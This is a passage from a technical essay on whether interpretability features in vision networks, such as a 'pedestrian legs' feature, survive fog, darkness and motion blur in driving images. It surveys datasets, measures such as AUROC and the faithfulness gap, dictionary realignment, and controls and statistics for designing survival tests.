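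Those averages came from synthetic images with a single shade per colour, but the directions also worked on natural photographs with varied shades and lighting. This is modest evidence that a causal effect can carry over to new lighting. The evidence does not cover fog or darkness severe enough to hide the colour.

A feature's strong effect under familiar conditions doesn't guarantee that it will survive a degraded image either. In language models, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two kinds of vector that push a model towards a task, such as giving antonyms. "Function vectors" had the stronger effect when extracted from prompts in the usual format, but their effect often weakened when they were extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts. The other kind had more consistent effects. Choosing the feature with the largest effect in clear weather might similarly select one that depends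 on clear weather.

The output also depends on how features combine. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) split the contributions to an image classifier's output into those with positive and those with negative weights. It used the ratio R = 1 + b·c to measure how much the two groups cancel, where c is the cosine of the angle between their responses and b is 1 when the responses are equally large. A ratio below 1 means the groups partly cancel.

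Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 34.7% under the strongest noise and to 25.9% under the strongest blur. For the background of the images, the average c moved from −0.14 to −0.45, so the groups cancelled more. One feature's contribution could therefore stay the same while the contributions around it changed. Accuracy fell as cancellation increased, so cancellation does not by itself make the output steadier.

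### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a pedestrian whose legs are not in the image, like the one 150 m away in the earlier fog example. A "pedestrian legs" feature should not activate there, but a test that counts this person as a positive example will record a failure.

Invisible pedestrians can lower the score a lot. Suppose half of the pedestrians in a foggy test set are invisible, and the feature responds to them exactly as it does to empty fog. Its AUROC is still 0.98 on the visible half but 0.5 on the invisible half, so the overall score is 0.74, almost the same as in fog B. The same score could therefore come from a damaged feature or from a sound feature given images that don't show all the pedestrians.

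A feature can also stay active because it responds to the pavement rather than the person. Suppose legs and pavement each add 2 to its activation. In clear air, a person on the pavement scores 4 and an empty pavement scores 2. If fog hides the thin legs but leaves the broad pavement visible, both score 2, so the feature now detects only pavement. It would still have a high AUROC if most negative examples were sky and road surface, but it would miss everyone who had stepped into the road.

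Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, measured this kind of dependence for concept vectors. They used Net2Vec to fit vectors for more than 50 concepts in seven general vision networks, including two object detectors. Then they cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto ten kinds of background and measured how well each vector still outlined the object. The table gives the change in IoU on two backgrounds compared with a mix of all kinds. A *localised* vector is an average of vectors fitted to single images.

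| Concept | Road, Net2Vec | Road, localised | Machinery, Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3% | +1.9% | −6.9% |
| Car | −6.8% | −2.5% | −27.5% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −5.3% | −19.7% |

The "person" vectors changed little on roads. Results for street signs were worse on roads, where signs are normally found, and Schwalbe and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also warn about wild animals on roads, but their measurements give that example little support. With Net2Vec, results on roads fell by 0.9% for the red fox and rose by 0.7% for the wild boar.

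To test whether a background bias came from the example images or from the network, the study refitted the vectors on objects with random backgrounds. Any bias that this removes came from the examples, while bias that remains may lie in the network's own activations. "Person" was among the concepts that improved most, which suggests that the original vectors had encoded some background from their examples, even though the road test barely revealed it. The study did not test fog or darkness, and the detector may still find an object that a vector outlines badly.

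In the last case, the network uses a different feature to detect cars at night. By day, a feature for car bodies is active on cars. After dark the bodies are nearly black, and the network relies on a feature for headlights instead. The car-body feature has lost its response strength and selectivity, but the network may detect oncoming cars as reliably as before. It would now miss those cars if the headlight feature were removed, while removing the car-body feature would change nothing.

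A researcher who followed only the car-body feature would report a failure, while one who followed only the detections would report no problem and overlook unlit parked cars, which the headlight feature cannot find. Training a second dictionary on night images would not show what had changed, because two dictionaries can differ by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some SAE features fail to reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed, even when the subspace they span does. These unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. A feature missing from the night dictionary may therefore be one that this training run did not learn.

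### Coverage and the faithfulness gap

A dictionary trained on clear images may lack directions that the model uses in fog. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a distance for this mismatch, called the *faithfulness gap*.

They start from the table M, the average of h·hᵀ over many inputs, where h is the list of activations. The leading r eigenvectors of M are the perpendicular directions that carry the most energy, meaning the largest average squared activation. Together they span the *active subspace*. The dictionary has a subspace of the same size, spanned by its own r leading directions. If Π_shift and Π_dict are the matrices that project activations onto the two subspaces, the gap is

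Δ = ‖Π_shift − Π_dict‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

In a layer with two units and r = 1, for example, the dictionary covers one direction. If fog rotates the model's main direction 30 degrees away from that direction, the gap is √2·sin 30°, or about 0.71. If the main direction has an energy of 9 and the perpendicular direction has an energy of 1, the old dictionary misses an energy of 3, while a dictionary aligned with the main direction would miss 1.

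Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the active subspace can move when the activations change:

‖Π_shift − Π_clear‖ ≤ (2/γ_clear) · ‖M_shift − M_clear‖

γ_clear is the difference in energy between the weakest direction inside the clear-image subspace and the strongest one outside it. If their energies are nearly equal, a small change can swap the two directions. The bound is only an upper limit. For example, if fog A halved every activation in the layer, M would fall to a quarter of its size, but its directions would not rotate and the gap would not grow.

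The second bound relates the gap to the excess loss, the energy that the dictionary's subspace misses beyond what the best subspace of that size would miss:

(γ_shift/2)·Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)·Δ²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the highest and lowest energies of any direction under the shift, and γ_shift is the counterpart of γ_clear. When γ_shift is above zero, any gap causes some extra energy to be lost, and the loss is at most proportional to the gap squared. In the two-unit example, both sides equal 2, which is exactly the extra energy lost.

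The gap can be small even when the features are badly damaged. In near-total darkness, the activations might hardly vary from image to image, so a few directions would cover them well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models for geographic imagery, checks for such a collapse with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the energy in each direction. Four directions with equal energy give a ratio of 4, while energies of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.1. The gap also gives most weight to high-energy directions, so it could miss the loss of a faint pedestrian feature.

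### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues propose to close the gap with a method they call the *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE). It needs about 2,000 activations from the new conditions, without labels, and computes the new dictionary directly instead of by gradual training:

1. **Rotate.** Replace the dictionary D with U_shift·T·U_dictᵀ·D, where the columns of each U are the leading directions of a subspace and T is a rotation. The method chooses the T that keeps the dictionary closest to the original.
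2. **Refit.** Adjust the directions to reconstruct the new activations more accurately, with penalties for leaving the active subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

GAE changes the directions that feature activations represent but leaves the encoder unchanged, so each input still activates the same features at the same strengths. It therefore cannot reactivate a feature that stopped activating in fog, or restore the selectivity lost in fog B. Lim and colleagues point out that keeping the activations does not guarantee that the features keep their meaning or causal effect.

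Their main experiments used two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs and *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The new conditions were web text written after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to elicit false statements. To measure causal effect, they removed the 32 most important features and divided the drop in the predicted word's score by the drop from removing all features. The table shows the results for a GPT-2 transcoder on the false-statement prompts.

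| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Causal effect of top features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The dictionary with no gap had the weakest causal effect, so good coverage did not ensure a strong causal effect in this experiment. A likely reason is that the rotation compressed a dictionary built for 768 dimensions into only 32. For the GPT-2 SAE, where the method kept 512 dimensions, rotation alone raised the causal measure from 1.13 to 1.30 on the same kind of prompts.

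On GPT-2, the full method beat every alternative, including retraining the dictionary on the new text, on all three of the study's measures. It took half a second, while retraining took about 39 minutes. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the causal measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

One reason for caution about the explanation is that GAE also improved the causal measure on held-out text from the original training collection, from 1.01 to 1.11 for the GPT-2 transcoder. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between samples, but refitting may help whether or not the data has shifted. Another reason is that they chose the method's settings separately for each condition, partly by the same causal measure on held-out data.

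For SAEs, the gap was large even on familiar text. The GPT-2 SAE had a gap of 9.76 on familiar text and 10.98 on financial filings, out of a maximum of 11.31 for 64 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would typically be about 10.8 apart. The transcoder's gap grew more, from 5.89 to 9.79.

None of the experiments by Lim and colleagues, including those in the appendices, used images. They tested only language models and a small artificial network with random numbers as input. Their bounds are geometric, so they would also apply to a vision model's activations. Experiments are still needed to measure how far fog or darkness rotates a driving model's active subspace, and to test whether realignment would help.

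### Whether a feature should ignore the fog

A feature could be said to survive if it is invariant, so that a pedestrian produces the same activation in any weather. One argument for this standard is that a person is still a person in fog. Schwalbe and colleagues argue similarly that a fox should count as a fox on a road or in a field, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues include robustness to altered images among their measures of whether a probe has captured its concept. Invariance would also be practical because later layers have fixed weights. A feature that kept its scale would keep its effect on those layers, and one threshold would work in all conditions.

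However, a car has to slow down in fog, which it cannot do if its network has discarded every sign of fog. The meaning of an activation also depends on the weather. In the two-fog example, an activation of 2 in clear air is about 4.5 times as likely on a patch without a pedestrian as on one with a pedestrian. In fog A, the same activation is 90 times as likely on a patch with a pedestrian as on one without, and in fog B only 1.6 times as likely. A later layer therefore needs information about the weather to interpret the activation. Forcing the feature back up to 4 in fog B would hide how weak the evidence is.

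Some driving systems represent the weather deliberately. *CAFuser* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2024) combines a camera with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and an event camera (which registers changes in brightness). Its network uses the camera image to compute a "condition token", a list of numbers that represents the weather and light. Training matches the token to descriptions such as a rainy night with a wet road. The token influences how the network combines the sensors, so it could, for example, rely more on radar for distant objects in fog.

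Brödermann and colleagues report first place on MUSES, a benchmark of 2,500 real scenes recorded by day and night in clear weather, rain, fog and snow. That rank reflects the whole system, not just the token. *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies a similar token to control how a detector uses its lidar and radar branches.

The two aims are compatible if the network stores the object and the weather in different directions. Suppose the first direction represents pedestrians and the second represents fog. A clearly visible person might then have values of (4, 0) along these directions in clear air and (4, 3) in light fog. A pedestrian detector can use the first number without adjustment, while a speed controller uses the second. DINOv2 has features for illumination and motion blur, which suggests it may separate objects from viewing conditions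 in this way.

Comparing whole lists of activations would penalise this arrangement, because the two lists are 3 apart even though the pedestrian feature has not changed. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also checks whether larger shifts coincide with wrong predictions. It makes more sense to require a pedestrian feature to stay constant only while the person is clearly visible. After that, its activation should fall as the evidence for a person weakens, and the fog feature's activation should rise.

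## How to design a test of feature survival

A test of feature survival compares a feature's behaviour in clear and degraded images. The main difficulty is keeping everything except the image quality the same. For a feature such as "pedestrian legs", a researcher could proceed in six steps:

1. **Choose a model and layers.** A claim about a driving model needs a test on that model, because CLIP or DINOv2 may behave differently. A result from one layer may not hold in another, so it is worth testing an early and a late one.
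2. **Fix the features on clear images.** Train the dictionary, choose and label the features, and decide how large a loss still counts as survival, such as a fall of 0.05 in AUROC.
3. **Obtain matched degraded images.** They should cover several severities and come from streets that played no part in step 2.
4. **Measure the feature at each severity.** Response strength is its average activation on pedestrian patches, and selectivity is its AUROC. To test meaning, show a rater the label and two degraded images, and ask which image activates the feature more. To test coverage, compute the faithfulness gap.
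5. **Ablate the feature.** Compare the change in the model's output in clear and degraded images.
6. **Repeat the measurements with controls.** These include random dictionaries, dictionaries trained from other random seeds, single units and linear probes.

Step 2 has to come before anyone looks at a degraded image, because measurement error makes some features look stable by chance. If 1,000 features all lose 0.05 of AUROC in fog, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.03, the ten that look most stable would appear to gain about 0.03 on average, but on new foggy images they would lose 0.05 like the rest.

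*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), a study of clear photographs, is a good model for this separation. Li trained SAEs on 4,000 images, set up the comparisons on 500, scored them on another 500, and scored them again on 500 from a separate part of the collection. Li also fixed the main pass mark before measuring and flagged every analysis added later.

### Software corruptions

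The ideal pair of images would show the same street, with the same people in the same positions, in clear air and in fog. Software can produce such pairs, but only with simulated weather.

The best-known software benchmark is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption, including fog and motion blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The scene and its labels stay the same, so any change in a feature must come from the corruption. A companion set, ImageNet-P, changes each image gradually over a sequence, which could help find the point where a feature starts to fail.

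Filters that simulate poor visibility get some of the physics wrong. Darkening a daytime photograph, for example, scales the signal and the noise together, so the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. When a camera collects a tenth of the light, the ratio falls by a factor of at least 3.2. The darkened photograph also keeps its daylight shadows and has no headlamp glare.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes another objection, that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications because they treat a model as having no prior knowledge of a corruption, even after it has processed the same one many times. A car's camera may record many frames in the same fog, so software that adapts during the drive could do better than a fixed network. If a vehicle uses such software, the test should include it.

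### Why synthetic fog has to depend on distance

ImageNet photographs come without distance measurements, so ImageNet-C's fog has a random cloudy texture but does not thicken with distance. The table shows how much this matters for three pedestrians. It compares real fog with a visibility of 100 m to a uniform filter that has the same average effect on the three people.

| Distance to pedestrian | Contrast left in real fog | Contrast left by uniform filter |
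|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 34% |
| 50 m | 22% | 34% |
| 100 m | 5% | 34% |

The filter obscures the nearest pedestrian too much and the most distant one, who is also the smallest in the image, far too little. In a test with this filter, a feature could fail on people who would be clearly visible in real fog and survive on people whom real fog would almost hide.

Real fog can make a near object stand out more from a distant background. Suppose a coat 10 m away has a brightness of 0.20, a building 100 m away has 0.25, and the fog has 0.90. In clear air the coat and the building differ by 0.05. In real fog the coat rises to 0.38 and the building to 0.87, so the difference grows to 0.49. The uniform filter shrinks the clear-air difference to 0.02.

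A uniform filter multiplies every pixel by one number and adds another, so a network that standardises each image's brightness and contrast would undo it almost completely. Real fog, however, needs a different correction at every distance.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* introduced Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset that avoids these problems. Its software estimates the distance at each pixel from a pair of stereo images, fills any gaps, and applies Koschmieder's law to add fog. The software renders each scene at five fog densities, with visibilities from about 600 m down to 50 m, so a researcher can follow a feature as the fog thickens.

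Simulated fog is less convincing in sunny scenes, because sharp shadows and high contrast remain under it. The refined set of 550 images therefore includes only overcast scenes in which the software had correctly taken the fog's brightness from the sky. Errors in the distance estimates also affect training. When the software filled gaps by copying the nearest known distance, a network trained on the resulting images scored a mean IoU of 36.2% on real fog, compared with 37.8% for the full method.

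The study also scored its networks separately for different distance ranges. A feature test should do the same, because an average over patches gives most weight to nearby pedestrians, who cover more of the image.

In computer-generated scenes, the distance to every object is known exactly. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, rendered 25,000 such scenes with fog. But even in clear air, a feature may respond differently to a rendered pedestrian than to a real one, so a test that uses rendered fog needs rendered clear images as its baseline.

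### Restyled images and fog chambers

Generative networks can restyle a clear photograph to look like night. In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) did this with CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. They copied the labels from the daytime originals. They warn that the results contain unrealistic artefacts, and their first version changed the overall appearance less than they wanted.

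A more serious problem for a feature test is that the generator starts from a well-exposed photograph, so it may produce details of a pedestrian that a camera could not have recorded at night. If a feature responds to those details, that does not show that it would survive real darkness.

A fog chamber allows a test with real droplets, a real camera and objects that stay in place while the fog changes. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* mentions a small prototype that produced even fog at stable visibilities for testing drivers. The chamber's length limits how well it can reproduce distant objects. To give a pedestrian at the end of a 30 m chamber the same contrast as one 50 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, the operator would have to reduce the visibility to 60 m, but the pedestrian would still appear 1.7 times too large.

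### Repeated drives over the same route

Only real drives combine real weather with real traffic. For *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool drove Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and repeated every route in clear daytime weather. For the earlier Dark Zurich dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues drove laps of the city by day, at twilight and at night on the same date.

| Dataset | Degraded images | Conditions | Match to clear image |
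|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with 75 corruptions | 15 types, five severities | Same photograph |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 550 refined scenes and 20,000 others | Fog, five densities | Same photograph |
| ACDC | 4,006 labelled | 1,000 fog, 1,006 night, 1,000 rain, 1,000 snow | Same route, whole GPS tracks aligned |
| Dark Zurich | 5,336 unlabelled, 201 labelled | Twilight and night; labels for night only | Same lap, nearest GPS position |

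Comparing whole objects is safer than comparing individual pixels, because GPS brings the two cameras close together but does not align their images. Sakaridis and colleagues tried to warp daytime predictions to fit the twilight images in Dark Zurich, but their software found too few matching points for 1,852 of 2,920 pairs. ACDC has 400 training images for each condition, but *BTSeg* (2023) had only 277 left for fog and 346 for night after filtering.

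A researcher can compare a road-sign feature on the same sign in the clear and bad-weather images. But people and vehicles move between drives, so the researcher can compare a pedestrian feature only across groups of pedestrians. ACDC was first released with labels only for the bad-weather images, so someone using that version would have to label the pedestrians in the clear ones. Labelling a bad-weather image took 3.3 hours on average.

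The ACDC dataset includes only strong examples of each condition, so it cannot show how a feature declines as fog thickens. It also excludes combinations such as fog at night. The most informative design would measure the decline with fog simulated from depth data, then check the results against real drives. If real fog with a visibility of 100 m degrades the feature much more than simulated fog with the same visibility, the simulation leaves out an important effect of real fog.

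A second drive along each route in clear weather is a useful control, because features will vary somewhat between any two drives. Only a loss greater than that variation is evidence that the weather damaged the features.

### Differences that come with the weather

Night scenes usually contain fewer pedestrians, which can make a reliable feature look worse. The earlier feature averages 4 on pedestrian patches and 1 elsewhere. If pedestrians cover 5% of patches by day but only 1% at night, the average activation over all patches falls from 1.15 to 1.03 even if the feature has not changed. At the threshold of 2.5, the share of the feature's alarms that are correct falls from 41% to 12%.

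AUROC avoids this error because it does not depend on how common pedestrians are, but it is still affected by which pedestrians are present. If people at night mostly stand near street lamps or close to the car, the comparison is still unfair. The researcher should compare pedestrians of similar size and distance on similar streets, or weight them so that the two groups match.

Drivers also slow down in fog. A camera that saves one image per second records a pedestrian twice as often at 36 km/h as at 72 km/h, and the slower car causes half as much motion blur. Sampling by distance instead of time removes the difference in counts. ACDC's images are at least 50 m or 20 seconds apart, whichever comes first, so distance sets the spacing at any speed above 9 km/h. To control for blur, the researcher can compare images taken at similar speeds or repeat the clear drive at the speed of the foggy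 one.

The camera's position can also change with the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted ACDC's camera in front of the windscreen for clear and night drives, but behind it for fog, rain and snow. Some of the difference between ACDC's foggy and clear images may therefore come from the glass. A new test could avoid this confound by recording the clear drives from behind the windscreen too.

### Labels in the dark

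Labels tend to be less reliable for images taken in the dark. When Sakaridis and colleagues inspected 345 labelled night images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, about 70% had severe labelling errors, such as sky labelled as building. Such errors can make an intact feature look damaged. If a fifth of the patches labelled "pedestrian" show something else, a feature with a true AUROC of 0.98 will score about 0.88.

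ACDC's annotators worked in two stages to reduce such errors. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the degraded image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in and correct the labels. A mask marks every pixel whose label changed between the stages as "invalid", meaning the degraded image alone was not enough to identify it. Dark Zurich uses a similar procedure, and about a quarter of its labelled pixels are invalid.

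A survival test should score valid and invalid areas of the image separately. Otherwise, it might count a feature as failing when it doesn't respond to legs that are missing from the image. The mask that marks these areas is only approximate, because a network might use faint evidence that a person overlooks.

The clear image also won't show a pedestrian who was there only at night. If the person is hidden throughout the night video too, annotators may leave the area unlabelled or label it as background, and the test will not count a model's failure to detect the person. Other sensors could help. For the MUSES dataset, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues recorded their data in sync with the camera, partly to improve labels in difficult conditions.

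### Separating a feature's activation from its influence

To ablate an SAE feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from every patch and runs the remaining layers. Ablating a feature that is inactive in fog has no effect on foggy images. A smaller effect in fog can therefore come from a weaker activation, from later layers that respond less to the feature, or from both.

Dividing the effect of removing a feature by its activation helps to distinguish a weaker activation from a weaker response in later layers. Suppose removing an activation of 4 lowers the model's pedestrian score by 2 in clear air, or 0.5 per unit. In fog the activation is 2. If removing it lowers the score by 1, the later layers respond as before and only the activation has weakened. If the score falls by just 0.2, or 0.1 per unit, the later layers also respond much less to the feature.

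Adding the same small amount of the feature's direction to the network's activations for clear and foggy images tests the later layers even where the feature is inactive, but the result depends on the amount added. Li used only ablation because it has no such amount to tune. It therefore makes sense to report results from both methods.

A single score can miss other changes in the output. Li's error measure, which compares features from two SAEs, can be adapted to compare clear air with fog:

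ε = Σ‖δ_fog − δ_clear‖² / Σ‖δ_clear‖²

Here δ is the change the ablation causes in the model's whole output, and the sums are over all images. The error is 0 when the effects are identical. Li required an error of at most 0.25, which an effect in the same direction but half as large would just meet. This version requires patches to line up between the images being compared, so it suits software-generated fog but not repeated drives.

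Correlations between a feature and the model's detections cannot replace such interventions. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on artificial images in which a visual property, such as a shape, tended to appear with one answer, then tested it on images in which the property appeared with the opposite answer. A method based only on correlations identified the direction of the property's true effect in 18% of cases, while a method that used the model's internal gradients did so in 92%. Fog tests carry the same risk, because the surroundings of pedestrians in fog may differ from those in the training images.

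### Random dictionaries

If random directions survive fog as well as a trained feature does, the trained feature's survival is not very informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs with partly random ones on language models. The partly random SAEs had either their dictionary directions or their encoder fixed at random values, or had directions that could move only slightly from a random start.

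The best partly random SAEs came close to the trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could explain their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's factual answers. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

The results suggest that training still helps. The best editing score came from the SAE whose directions could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in that model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.56. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons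 on concept detection and editing.

There is much less evidence for vision models. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared Prisma's SAEs for four layers of CLIP with SAEs that had entirely random weights. They looked at images that activated rarely active features at different strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They concluded that the difference between trained and random SAEs was "not always sharp". The appendix reports no scores, so readers can't tell from it how large the difference is.

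To test whether fog degrades a trained SAE's feature specifically or the whole layer, the researcher can train a second SAE with fixed random directions on the same activations and use the same clear images to choose its best "pedestrian" feature. If both features lose 0.05 of AUROC in fog, the loss probably reflects the layer as a whole. For the ablation step, random directions of the same length provide a similar control.

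### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A feature may also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. Li matched each sampled feature to the feature with the closest direction in another SAE, ablated the two separately and compared the effects on the vision model's output. The table gives the share of pairs that met the pass mark, and the share of features that met it in all four other SAEs.

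| Model and layer | Directions in SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li matched features to an SAE with fixed random directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This shows that the test is hard to pass by chance, but random directions would rarely align with a trained feature anyway. The low shares may also partly reflect limited training data, since Li trained the DINOv2 SAEs on about a million activations, while Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million.

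If a "pedestrian legs" feature appears in only one of five SAEs, its failure in fog may reveal more about that SAE than about the vision model. A researcher should therefore repeat the survival test with several seeds. Li also found a cheap way to predict which pairs will pass, using only the layer where the SAEs operate:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the two directions, ρ is the similarity between the two features' activations across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Predicting success whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs on the first scoring images.

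Li measured ρ on clear photographs, and it could change in fog. With r = 1, c = 0.97 and ρ = 0.95, the error is 0.16 and the pair should pass. If fog lowers ρ to 0.80, the error rises to 0.45. Two features that look interchangeable in clear air may therefore not be interchangeable in fog, so a survival test should recompute the error on foggy images.

### Single units and linear probes

Simpler detectors help to locate a failure. The researcher picks the single unit that best detects pedestrians in clear images and trains a linear probe on the same images. If the unit survives fog as well as the SAE feature does, the SAE has added little for this purpose. A second probe, trained on foggy images from separate drives, tests whether the layer still contains the information in another form. When an SAE feature loses its selectivity in fog, the two probes suggest different explanations:

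| Probe trained on clear images | Probe trained on foggy images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works in fog | Works in fog | The layer still holds the information in its usual form, but the SAE feature misses it |
| Fails in fog | Works in fog | The information has taken an unfamiliar form |
| Fails in fog | Fails in fog | The information is missing from the image, an earlier layer lost it, or a linear probe cannot read it |

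The comparison isn't entirely fair to the SAE, because a probe is trained on pedestrian labels and the SAE isn't. But the SAE has an advantage over single units, since a dictionary with 24,576 directions offers far more chances of a good match than a layer with 768 units. Scoring every detector on images that weren't used to choose it removes the advantage of a lucky match.

### Resampling by drive

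Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 500 frames from one drive contain much less information than 500 unrelated photographs. If every drive has m frames and results within a drive have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent frames by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 40 drives have 500 frames each, and the correlation ρ between frames from the same drive is 0.1. The variance of the estimated detection rate is then about 51 times what it would be if the frames were independent, so the 20,000 frames give about as much information as 390 independent ones. For a feature that detects 80% of pedestrians, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% interval of 79.4% to 80.6%. Accounting for the correlation widens the interval to about 76% to 84%.

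To estimate the interval from data, the researcher draws 40 drives at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames from each. The clear and foggy drives of one route stay together. The researcher then recalculates the loss in AUROC and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Spacing images 50 m apart, as in ACDC, reduces the correlation between images but does not remove it, because images from one drive share the same weather and camera.

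An interval reflects variation only across the units that the researcher resamples. Li resampled features while keeping the SAEs fixed, so those intervals cover variation between features but not between seeds or streets.

### Testing many features

If fog changed nothing, a 5% significance test on 24,576 features would still flag about 1,200 of them. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Janizek and colleagues used it when testing the 20,000 most common English words as possible visual concepts. But they ran a t-test on results from resampled sets of images as if each set were a new observation, so more resampling can make a result look more significant without adding any images.

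Correcting for multiple comparisons across a whole dictionary of features lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.000002, and estimating a p-value that small directly takes at least half a million resamples. For a list of 100 features, fixed in step 2, the threshold is 0.0005.

A feature is best counted as surviving only if the whole interval for its loss lies below the limit set in step 2. Finding no significant loss is not evidence of survival, because a very small test would find no significant loss in any feature. With a limit of 0.05, an estimated loss of 0.02 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.04 supports survival, while the same estimate with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10 is inconclusive. A claim that all 100 listed features survived needs no correction for multiple testing, because every one has to pass, but a claim about whichever features happened to pass does need one.

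An average across features can hide the failures that matter most. If 99 features are unchanged and "pedestrian legs" falls from 0.98 to 0.55, the average loss is only about 0.004, so the researcher should also report the worst features by name. The losses measured for these features will tend to be too large, because noise helps determine which of the 100 features look worst. To correct for this, the researcher can pick the worst features using half of the drives and measure them again on the other half.

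## What experiments show about features in degraded images

No published study appears to track the SAE features or concept vectors of a driving model through fog, darkness and blur. The nearest evidence comes from general vision models. Researchers have corrupted photographs and measured how a network's activations changed, and have tested SAE features on pictures that were unfamiliar for reasons other than weather, such as pencil sketches. These experiments can show what kinds of failure occur and which measurements detect them, but not how much fog a pedestrian feature in a particular car would tolerate, because that also depends on the car's camera, network and training images.

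### Fine details and faint details

Physics predicts some of the order in which features should fail. Suppose a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats every P pixels, and motion smears the image by L pixels across the stripes. The share of the stripes' contrast that remains is

|sin(πL/P)| / (πL/P)

The table shows the results of this formula for objects 30 m away. The smears are those calculated earlier for a turning car, 3.5 pixels for a 10 ms exposure and 10.5 pixels for a 30 ms exposure at night. An object and an equally wide strip of background count as one repeat of a pattern.

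| Detail | Repeats every | Contrast left, 3.5-pixel smear | Contrast left, 10.5-pixel smear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on a coat | 4 pixels | 14% | 11% |
| Legs and the gap between them | 10 pixels | 81% | 5% |
| Body against background | 34 pixels | 98% | 85% |
| Rear of a car against background | 120 pixels | almost 100% | 99% |

The direction of the blur also matters. Horizontal blur erases vertical edges, such as those of legs and posts, but leaves horizontal edges sharp, such as those of kerbs and rooflines.

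At a given distance, fog reduces the contrast of large and small details by the same factor, so it hides faint details before strong ones. Suppose a coat differs from its background by a quarter of the camera's brightness range, while the pattern on the coat varies by only 4% of that range. At 60 m, in fog with 100 m visibility, the coat still differs from the background by about 10 grey levels out of 255, but the pattern varies by less than 2, which is below the noise of the small camera in the earlier example.

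Fine patterns have a high *spatial frequency*. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog lowers contrast at all of them. The noise in a dark image is spread over all frequencies, but natural scenes have much less contrast at high frequencies than at low ones, so the noise hides fine details first.

The texture of clothes, fur or road surfaces is usually fine and faint, so features for texture should generally fail before features for shape. Lane markings are an exception. They are thin but have strong contrast, so blur is more likely to obscure them than fog is.

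### How much networks depend on texture

Losing texture matters only if the network relies on it. In the late 2010s, convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet became known for relying on texture where people rely on shape. Newer networks seem to rely less on texture.

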